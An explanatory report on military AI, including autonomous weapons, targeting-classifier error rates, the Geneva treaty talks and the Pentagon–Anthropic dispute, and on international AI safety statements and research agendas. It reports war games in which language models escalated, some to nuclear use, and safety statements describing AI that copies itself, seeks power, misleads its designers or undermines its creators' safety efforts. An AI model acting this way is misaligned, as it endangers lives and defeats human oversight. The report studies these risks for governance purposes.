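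An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a drone that searches an area and dives at whatever its software classifies as a tank, unlike a drone that a pilot steers by video. Armies have used autonomous drones in a few conflicts but not yet widely, according to activists cited in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

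The main fear about autonomous weapons is unlawful killing for which nobody is held responsible. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. If an autonomous drone kills a family, the commander may not have chosen that target, and the programmer may not have known where the drone would be used. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a court might convict neither. But a commander who knowingly launches a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians is already breaking the law. Responsibility is harder to assign when a well-tested system makes an unexpected mistake.

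Other software recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. It can make errors, and its users can trust it too much, as in the hospitals and welfare offices described earlier, but here a mistake may kill someone within the hour.

AI can also help commanders interpret warnings and choose a response, perhaps in a nuclear crisis. Even if it usually does this well, it might make war more likely by leaving leaders less time to think.

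### Wrong about half the people it flags

Suppose an army uses a classifier to pick out combatants in a city of 100,000 people, of whom 1% are combatants. It correctly identifies 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians. It flags 990 of the 1,000 combatants and 990 of the 99,000 civilians, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

In general, if p is the share of combatants and the classifier is right with probability a about everyone, the share of civilians among those flagged is

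(1 − a)(1 − p) / [(1 − a)(1 − p) + a·p].

The result depends heavily on p:

| Combatants in the population | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |

An army could test this software near a front line, where half the people are soldiers, and find that only one flag in 100 is wrong. If it then used the software in the city, half the flags would be wrong, even though the software was just as accurate. To get back to one wrong flag in 100, the software would have to classify civilians correctly about 99.99% of the time.

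### What a human reviewer can correct

A reviewer with independent information can remove most of these errors. If analysts with their own sources reject 90% of the wrongly flagged civilians and 5% of the combatants, 99 civilians and about 940 combatants remain, so civilians make up less than 10% of the list. But if the analysts see only the data the classifier used and usually defer to it, they might reject just 10% of the civilians. The list would still be 47% civilian, even though a person had approved each name.

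The time spent checking each name matters as much as the information available. One person can check all 1,980 names in 11 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need nearly 50 working weeks at an hour each. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza, knowing that it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

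Someone reviewing the list can't catch some errors. The ten combatants whom the classifier missed aren't on it, so nobody will review them. If the training data labeled everyone in a militant's phone contacts as a militant, a reviewer who applies the same rule will repeat the mistake. Confirming someone's identity also doesn't make an attack lawful, because he may have surrendered or be at home with his children. Somebody has to check for this just before the strike, which isn't possible if the weapon selects the time of attack itself.

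### Escalation in simulated crises

Researchers have used war games to test how language models act in crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which five models ran eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five models escalated to some degree, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London pitted three newer models against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was much rarer.

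These results don't measure how likely a real war is. A model may treat the exercise as fiction, and human players also do things in war games that they would never do in office. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models and national security experts made broadly similar choices in a fictional conflict between the United States and China, but differed significantly on particular actions. The games are still a good reason not to give a general-purpose chatbot much influence over decisions in a crisis, because its advice can be aggressive in ways its developers did not predict.

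The argument about speed applies however aggressive the models are. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide and judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If both sides automate their responses to gain a few seconds, nobody may have time to question a false alarm. Trading programs caused a similar problem in May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A missile strike can't be reversed, whereas stock exchanges can suspend trading and cancel absurd transactions.

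Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision is necessary but not enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026), the physicist Karen Hallberg, who heads the Pugwash Conferences on disarmament, also warns against letting algorithms analyse satellite images or interpret military situations for nuclear commanders. A president who makes the final decision alone but relies on a mistaken AI assessment still satisfies most definitions of human control.

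### The case for military AI

Supporters argue that autonomous weapons could be more precise. Software doesn't get tired, frightened or vengeful, and it might recognise a school that an exhausted gunner would miss. Defensive systems already shoot down incoming missiles faster than people could react. Drones that can find their own way to a target keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, which matters a great deal to a country like Ukraine that has fewer soldiers than its invader. Supporters also see these weapons as a deterrent, since a government that gives them up while its rivals build them may invite an attack.

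Precision protects civilians only if the target is correctly identified. Better targeting may also lead to more attacks. If AI halves the number of civilians killed per strike but armies use it to find and strike three times as many targets, civilian deaths rise by 50%. Whether armies would do this depends more on their orders than on the technology. The case for autonomy is strongest for defensive systems, because a missile over the sea is much easier to identify than a combatant in a city. Few campaigners want to ban these systems.

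The deterrence argument for autonomous weapons is harder to rebut, because a ban would be difficult to verify. A software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. But rivals reason the same way, and weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first make a crisis more dangerous for both sides. Autonomous weapons also need far fewer people to operate them, so rulers are no longer constrained by the possibility that their own soldiers will refuse orders.

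### How the fields came to oppose the same weapons

Human rights groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter warned of an arms race in weapons so cheap that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

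Many ethics researchers and human rights lawyers object to autonomous weapons because they think a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Safety researchers worry more about unpredictable behaviour and arms races, and security researchers about weapons being hacked or reaching terrorists. A UN resolution quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* includes many of these concerns, listing an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons to "unauthorized recipients".

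The best survey of researchers' opinions on weapons work is now seven years old. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied in autumn 2019. They rated support for military work in their own country from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support):

| Research on | Average rating | Strongly opposed |
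|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Of the researchers, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These are stated intentions, and it is easier to say in a questionnaire that you would resign than to do it. But the researchers may have had a recent example in mind. In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested.

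Although the researchers strongly opposed autonomous weapons, they did not rate them among the five most important problems to manage. Zhang and colleagues asked about 13 problems, and the top five included biased criminal justice and unsafe self-driving cars. The differences were small, since nearly every problem scored about 2.5 out of 3.

Opinions may well have changed since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as companies' policies have. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. More recent evidence of staff opinion is anecdotal. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting the limits that Anthropic had set for the Pentagon, but they may not be representative of their colleagues.

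### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At its review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, states promised to develop new rules within two years. These rules may or may not be legally binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

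*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed on the last night of the conference. At about 2 a.m., it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's president confirmed the change of verb to AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The president thought the next two years should be used to clarify which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states may regulate.

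The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities. A 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. Its successor, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. The resolutions aren't binding, and a large majority that excludes the main arms producers can't do much to restrain them.

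China's position is less clear than Russia's. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a safety institute, quotes the 2023 call by China's UN ambassador to "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur". China then abstained on the 2024 resolution. In a 2018 position paper, it had supported banning a very narrow class of weapons that cannot be stopped once launched and that learn by themselves to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict China very little.

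The United States has relied on its own rules. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not prohibit autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the United States and Russia also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5, according to the United Nations. China did not vote against it or abstain.

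Agreement is closest on nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control them. A year later, the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia opposed that text in committee. The United States had a new president by then, but a government can also accept the principle without wanting the UN to supervise it.

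The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects humans can't understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Supporters could negotiate such a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. A treaty without them would bind its members and might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not stop the countries most likely to build them.

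### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Without a treaty, a company's contract terms can be one of the few limits on military AI. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, signed in July 2025, prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before his deadline for it to agree. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

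Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge said the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

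The department has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights within the law. A commander can't plan an operation around software that its maker might restrict halfway through. But "any lawful use" offers little protection where the law is unsettled, as it is for autonomous weapons. The government demanding that term is also helping to block new law in Geneva. A company can decline a contract, and punishing it for doing so could discourage other suppliers from setting limits. If other suppliers set no limits, the army can buy from them instead.

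Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is also narrower than the campaigners'. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. A more reliable model could remove that objection, but would not satisfy people who think no machine should decide to kill a person.

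## Priorities agreed at international scientific meetings

Since 2023, scientists from China and the West have signed joint statements on AI's dangers at small meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), while governments have failed for more than a decade to agree on rules for autonomous weapons. Larger meetings in Singapore have produced two research agendas. Most participants work on AI safety, so these texts are better evidence of agreement between countries and between rival companies than between fields.

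### Five dialogues, from Oxford to London

Computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement by Russell's research centre, includes the full statement. The statement's 19 signatories feared that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. They wanted governments to require registration of powerful models, including open-source copies, and independent audits of leading developers. They also wanted immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain "red lines", which they didn't define.

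The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, supplied definitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid any AI system that:

- can copy or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help
- acts to increase its own power unduly
- makes it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- can carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that do serious financial or comparable damage
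- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories proposed that a country should have access to global markets only if its rules passed an international audit. But words like "unduly" leave much to a regulator's judgment, and enforcing the last line requires detecting successful deception. AI systems may already have crossed the line on cyberattacks. In British government tests, two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network, though a simulation can't show that they would cause serious losses in a real one. The statement has no legal force, so crossing a line has no automatic consequences.

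In September 2024 the group met in Venice and turned to enforcement. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces its recommendations, which include an international body to bring national safety authorities together. The group also proposed early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines. For example, if the red line is a model helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold might be a model matching an expert at fixing failed experiments. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the probability of harm is low. Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* describes the statement as relatively vague about the risks. The statement does refer back to the Beijing list, which names the outcomes to avoid.

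The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was about deception. The scientists declared that some existing AI systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, they called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, focused on human attackers. The full statement appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that criminals, terrorists and others with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree, through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed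 release. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They treated loss of control mainly as a later danger and said the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of it.

The cyberattack forecast runs until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. AI-assisted attacks rose this autumn, but Britain's NCSC saw no new abilities behind them.

Rapid progress in AI's hacking abilities may explain the change of subject. Misuse is also an easier topic for governments, because they can want to keep pathogens from terrorists without believing that AI could go rogue. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a July conference in Shanghai, judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support, while joint action against cyber, biological and chemical misuse might be more viable.

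The group's funding demands weakened over the same period. In Oxford the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund independent research in at least the same proportion. They repeated the figure in Beijing. In Venice they proposed independent global funds that would "eventually" reach a third of AI research and development. The London statement calls for sustained investment but gives no fraction.

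### Drafting the Singapore Consensus

The first Singapore Consensus came from a conference in April 2025. The conference's own page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, calls it a "living document" meant to identify technical research that experts broadly consider valuable. The first version covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The July 2026 version by Casper and Mindermann added a fourth area, societal resilience, and has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

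The 2026 text began as a draft based on existing work, mainly the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) and its predecessor, plus other lists of research priorities. The draft went to a steering committee of 14 and to everyone attending a meeting in Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, in writing or in person, and the draft was revised several times to bring out "points of broad consensus". The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as government officials, all in their individual capacities.

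This process favours ideas that few people object to over ideas that some people consider vital. Suppose 70 of 100 contributors consider one project the most urgent in the field and 30 consider it harmful, while all 100 think better benchmarks would be mildly useful. The final text will certainly include benchmarks but may omit the project. The starting draft also matters, because topics already in it stay unless someone objects, while someone has to argue for adding a new one.

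A list of agreed priorities can include caveats that reflect disagreement. For example, Casper and Mindermann recommend more research on scalable oversight, in which less capable AI systems help supervise more capable ones, but warn that it could increase risk by helping developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. They acknowledge in their conclusion that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research goals, but they don't say how many disagreed or about what.

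Signed statements suppress disagreement differently, since anyone who can't accept the text stays off the list. If each person independently has a 2% chance of rejecting a particular demand, the chance that everyone accepts it is

- 0.98^19 ≈ 68% for 19 people, as in Oxford
- 0.98^100 ≈ 13% for 100 people.

A small, like-minded group can therefore endorse a specific spending target that a larger group would probably reject. The Singapore text didn't require unanimity, but it left out policy, and with it most demands of this kind.

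### Four areas of research

The 2026 text follows the engineering principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses.

| Area | Main question | Example of research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How likely and how severe is the harm? | Tests that still work if a model recognises that it is being tested |
| Development | Does the system meet its specification, and is that the right specification? | Filtering dangerous material out of training data |
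| Control | Can people monitor a running system and intervene? | Keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable |
| Societal resilience | Can society withstand failures and recover from them? | Shared incident reports, and identity systems for AI agents |

Casper and Mindermann separated resilience from the rest because incidents of misuse and malfunction kept growing despite prevention. Even good prevention leaves a gap. If a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers and monitors accounts, and each layer independently misses 10% of harmful attempts, then 10 of every 10,000 attempts get past all three. The real number could be much higher, because a trick that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the filter. With a downloaded open-weight model, an attacker can train away the refusals and run the model without a filter or monitoring, so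 potentially all 10,000 get through. Society then has to depend on defences outside the model, such as patched software and DNA screening.

### Research that rivals can share

Competing companies and countries have a reason to keep research to themselves, but Casper and Mindermann argue that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", meaning that developers risk little by cooperating on it. They compare this cooperation to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. Their examples include risk thresholds, incident reports, standards for AI agents, and filters that remove child abuse material or bioweapon protocols from training data.

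The argument depends on how far an accident at one company hurts the others. Suppose a serious incident at either of two rivals would cost both of them $100 million in lost trust. The first has a data filter that would cut the second's yearly chance of an incident from 5% to 3%. Giving the filter away saves the first company an expected

0.02 × $100 million = $2 million a year,

so sharing pays as long as it costs less than that in lost advantage. A filter for bioweapon protocols probably qualifies, since hardly any customer chooses a chatbot for its knowledge of them. But a method that makes agents much more reliable might win the rival $20 million of the company's business, and the company would keep it secret. The safety research with the greatest commercial value is thus the hardest to share. Reliable agents are a prime example, as Casper and Mindermann themselves describe worries about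 reliability as a leading obstacle to selling agents.

Mechanisms built into chips could let a government prove to a rival what its data centres are running without revealing the model. Both would gain from this verification if they trusted the hardware, but either may distrust chips that the other designed.

### Power, jobs and weapons

The Singapore text covers technical research on general-purpose AI. It excludes AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. That scope would also exclude Amsterdam's Smart Check and the Epic sepsis model, although they are among the best-documented cases of unreliable AI.

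The paper also sorts its priorities into seven areas for policymakers: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. None of the seven is mainly about jobs, concentrated power or military AI. "AI agents in the economy" covers the reliability and security of agents, but not the workers they might replace.

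Labour, inequality and market concentration appear in a list of social effects that researchers should measure. Casper and Mindermann call the assessment of such effects "greatly under-emphasized in current research". They also discuss gradual disempowerment, but partly as a form of loss of control, so the worry about economic leverage enters the agenda as an alignment problem. They concede in their conclusion that better technical tools do little to promote "fair distribution of benefits, or checks on power".

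The proposal on weapons is to test whether general-purpose vision models would let many more people misuse autonomous drones. Such tests would address the spread of the technology but not the dispute in Geneva over what armies may do with it.

Because of these gaps, the text can't be cited as evidence of whether the contributors ranked hazards involving jobs, power or weapons highly. A researcher who fears a coup above all else could still agree that safety tests need improving.

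### The same people at several tables

Some scientists have shaped several of these texts. According to the signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 58 people signed at least one of the first four statements. Seven signed all four: the four convenors, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. All four convenors also sat on the 2026 Singapore steering committee. Eight of that committee's 14 members had signed at least one dialogue statement. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs a new United Nations panel.

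Most signatories are computer scientists. Others come from law, public policy, diplomacy and international relations. The security researcher Dawn Song takes part regularly. No signatory's listed post is in economics, although Hadfield trained in both economics and law. A few signatories work on ethics, such as Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance in Beijing. The Singapore meeting was somewhat broader, with contributors from Humane Intelligence and the Partnership on AI, which both work on the social effects of AI.

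Because of this overlap, similar conclusions in the Singapore text and the dialogue statements don't count as independent confirmation. The overlap extends to vocabulary. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may waste effort but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Casper and Mindermann borrow the phrase from the report, and the UN panel uses it too.

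### Two reviews of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report review evidence and leave policy to governments. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the 2026 edition's advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. The experts sorted risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

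In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 members published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026. Their mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

| Text | Who took part | What taking part implied | Recommendations |
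|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue statements | Usually a few dozen scientists and governance experts | Signing the whole statement | Laws, institutions and spending |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | More than 100 contributors | Commenting, without agreeing on every priority | Technical research |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | More than 100 experts, with nominated advisers | Contributing to a review of evidence | No policy recommendations |
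| UN panel's first report | 40 members from 37 countries | Broad agreement | No policy prescriptions |

Of these texts, the UN report is the best test of whether concern extends beyond the usual participants. Of the 40 members, only Bengio had signed any of the first four dialogue statements, and only he and Leslie Teo had contributed to the 2026 Singapore text. Eight members come from Africa, and the 40 include the journalist Maria Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online.

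The panel meant to focus on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and its summary covers more of this subject than the Singapore text does. The risks it lists include cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology, and the lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. The members also warn that AI could displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital, and that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could "enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". They estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

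This is evidence of convergence, because people from very different backgrounds accepted a short text that lists these hazards together. It is weaker evidence about priority, because the panel didn't rank the risks and members may each have insisted on including their own.

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions in a consultation before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills and equipment to use and assess AI. A detailed agenda for inspecting frontier models is of little use to a government that can't inspect them. The panel's next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio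 founded.

### From agreement to money

So far, these texts have most clearly influenced one another. The Venice statement built on the Beijing red lines, and the Singapore Consensus built on the International AI Safety Report. Showing that a text had changed funding would require evidence such as a grant programme that cites it, or a rise in spending on its priorities but not on other research.

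Nearly three years after scientists asked in the Oxford statement for a third of research budgets to go to safety, Casper and Mindermann reported that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. The appeal may have persuaded particular funders, but it evidently didn't change the overall trend.

The most promising leads for joint projects come from Singapore. The July text lists shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest. On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot of such reporting at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). A month earlier, his foreign minister had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*,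 reports that the minister thought it was too late to ask for a pause but still useful to build institutions that set safeguards and standards.

The text may not have caused either proposal, although the timing fits. Singaporean officials helped to organise the May meeting, and one sat on the steering committee, so the text may reflect plans the government already had. Both were still proposals. The pilot would become a joint project if other governments and companies began submitting reports to it, including reports that embarrassed them.

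More research funding would solve only part of the problem. Casper and Mindermann think existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Their agenda leaves out research on how to create those incentives, because that is AI policy.

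## Proposals for joint research

The Singapore agenda came mostly from researchers who already worked on AI safety. Getting them to work with ethics researchers is harder, because the two groups disagree about which harms matter most and why. Several proposals since 2021 assume that the two groups can work together without settling this disagreement.

### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement on what to do among people who have different reasons for doing it. Two people can vote for the same law to protect an endangered species, one because nature has value in itself and the other because the species might yield a medicine. Courts and parliaments rely on such agreements, since they would rarely decide anything if they had to settle their philosophical differences first.

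In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy. They recommend it when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent, and they think both conditions hold for the dispute between people focused on near-term harms and those focused on long-term harms. They worry that policymakers will treat a quarrelling community as a set of rival interest groups. In their view, a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. The cases are hand-picked, and the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons for wanting a treaty.

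Stix and Maas suggest several areas for cooperation, including military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse. They also suggest restricting tools that authorities can use to shape people's behaviour and values. Some people would support this to protect privacy today, and others to stop one generation from imposing its values on all later ones.

### How an agreement on audits could break

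Researchers from different fields can support the same policy without accepting each other's reasons. For example, a law might give independent auditors access to powerful models before release. An ethics researcher might support it because auditors could discover that a model treats some groups worse, an alignment researcher because auditors could look for deception, and a security researcher because auditors could test the model by attacking it. An economist might support it because buyers can't easily judge a model's quality themselves.

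The agreement lasts only as long as the audit allows enough time for both kinds of test. If testing for bias takes 30 working days and testing for dangerous abilities takes 40, a 70-day audit satisfies both camps. If legislators cut it to 40 days to spare small developers, somebody has to decide which harm matters more, a question the supporters had agreed to avoid. They may also disagree about how much of the results to publish, as they might over Amsterdam's welfare score.

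Stix and Maas anticipate this kind of failure. People who haven't examined their differences may not know where their agreement ends. A quick deal can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst case is agreement on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", which produces no policy and hides the dispute. They therefore advise tying every agreement to a concrete measure. For the audit law, that would mean specifying the tests, the number of days and the publication rules from the start. This would expose some disagreements early and probably lose the proposal some supporters, but the remaining support would be more valuable.

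### Four ways of handling the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which ethics and safety researchers deal with their differences.

| Approach | In practice | Possible benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | Exposes hidden assumptions | Entrenches positions and puts off newcomers |
| Disengagement | Refusing to discuss the differences | Less friction for a while | Leaves stereotypes unchallenged |
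| Compartmentalized coexistence | Sharing a conference but holding separate sessions | Keeps a coalition together | Neglects problems that fall between the fields |
| Critical bridging | Working together while stating disagreements openly | Joint tests and standards | Compromise may weaken justified criticism |

The dispute over the 2023 pause letter was largely confrontational. Most papers never mention the other field, which looks like disengagement but may only reflect specialization.

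Bridging could mean connecting communities, reconciling worldviews or working on shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh choose shared problems. The other two would require sociological and anthropological research that they did not attempt, and they expect joint work to bring the communities closer later. This is reasonable, since researchers can use the same dataset even if their philosophies differ. But Roytburg and Miller concluded from their co-authorship data that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. If so, a list of shared problems will change little unless funders pay for joint work and universities reward the results.

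Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's practical suggestions include workshops built around a disagreement, evaluations that both fields design, and joint red-teaming. Most of their other recommendations are questions for further research. They ask whether joint doctoral programmes or shared peer review standards would do more to create mixed communities, and whether some funding sources encourage hostility. They also want a classification of disagreements to show which conflicts need political negotiation because researchers cannot resolve them.

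They acknowledge that treating ethics and safety as two distinct fields is a simplification, and that they studied papers rather than lobbying or money. They also acknowledge setting aside goals that may be impossible to reconcile. As a result, they may underrate confrontation in cases where a compromise would help a company pass off weak measures as responsible ones.

### Shared benchmarks, venues and methods

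Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that require a model to resist jailbreaking and treat groups fairly at the same time. These would partly address a complaint they describe among engineers, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model. A useful benchmark would set a minimum score for each, because a model with 95 points out of 100 for resisting attacks and 55 for fairness has the same average as one with 75 for both. Even then, it couldn't show whether anyone should use AI for the task at all.

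Another proposal is for conferences to hold joint sessions and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. The mixed reviewing may be more valuable than the co-authorship requirement. Specialists in either method could reject a paper that combines interviews with simulated attacks, while requiring co-authors might only produce token ones.

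Their remaining proposal is to exchange methods. Ethics researchers could use mechanistic interpretability to find the source of a bias inside a model. Safety researchers could use participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to shape it, to decide which values a model's overseers should enforce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost no participatory methods in safety papers and no monitoring of models' written reasoning in ethics papers. But both fields are already interested in learning people's preferences and building them into AI systems.

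Some researchers call this kind of mixed work "sociotechnical AI safety". *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a Stanford workshop that brought the two communities together. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued there that the safety concern about mis-specified objectives is also a reason for wider participation. Designers who consult more people are more likely to notice what their objective leaves out.

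At the workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic also presented a model trained on principles that members of the public had helped write. It did modestly better on tests for bias than a model trained on principles written by researchers. But it is unclear how to interpret such results, and consulting the public this late may not remove biases that a model acquired earlier in training. Participants also identified neglected subjects, including the environmental cost of making AI hardware and the role of community advocacy groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety out of their comparison because they found it unclear how it differs from existing safety research.

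### Power as the common source of harm

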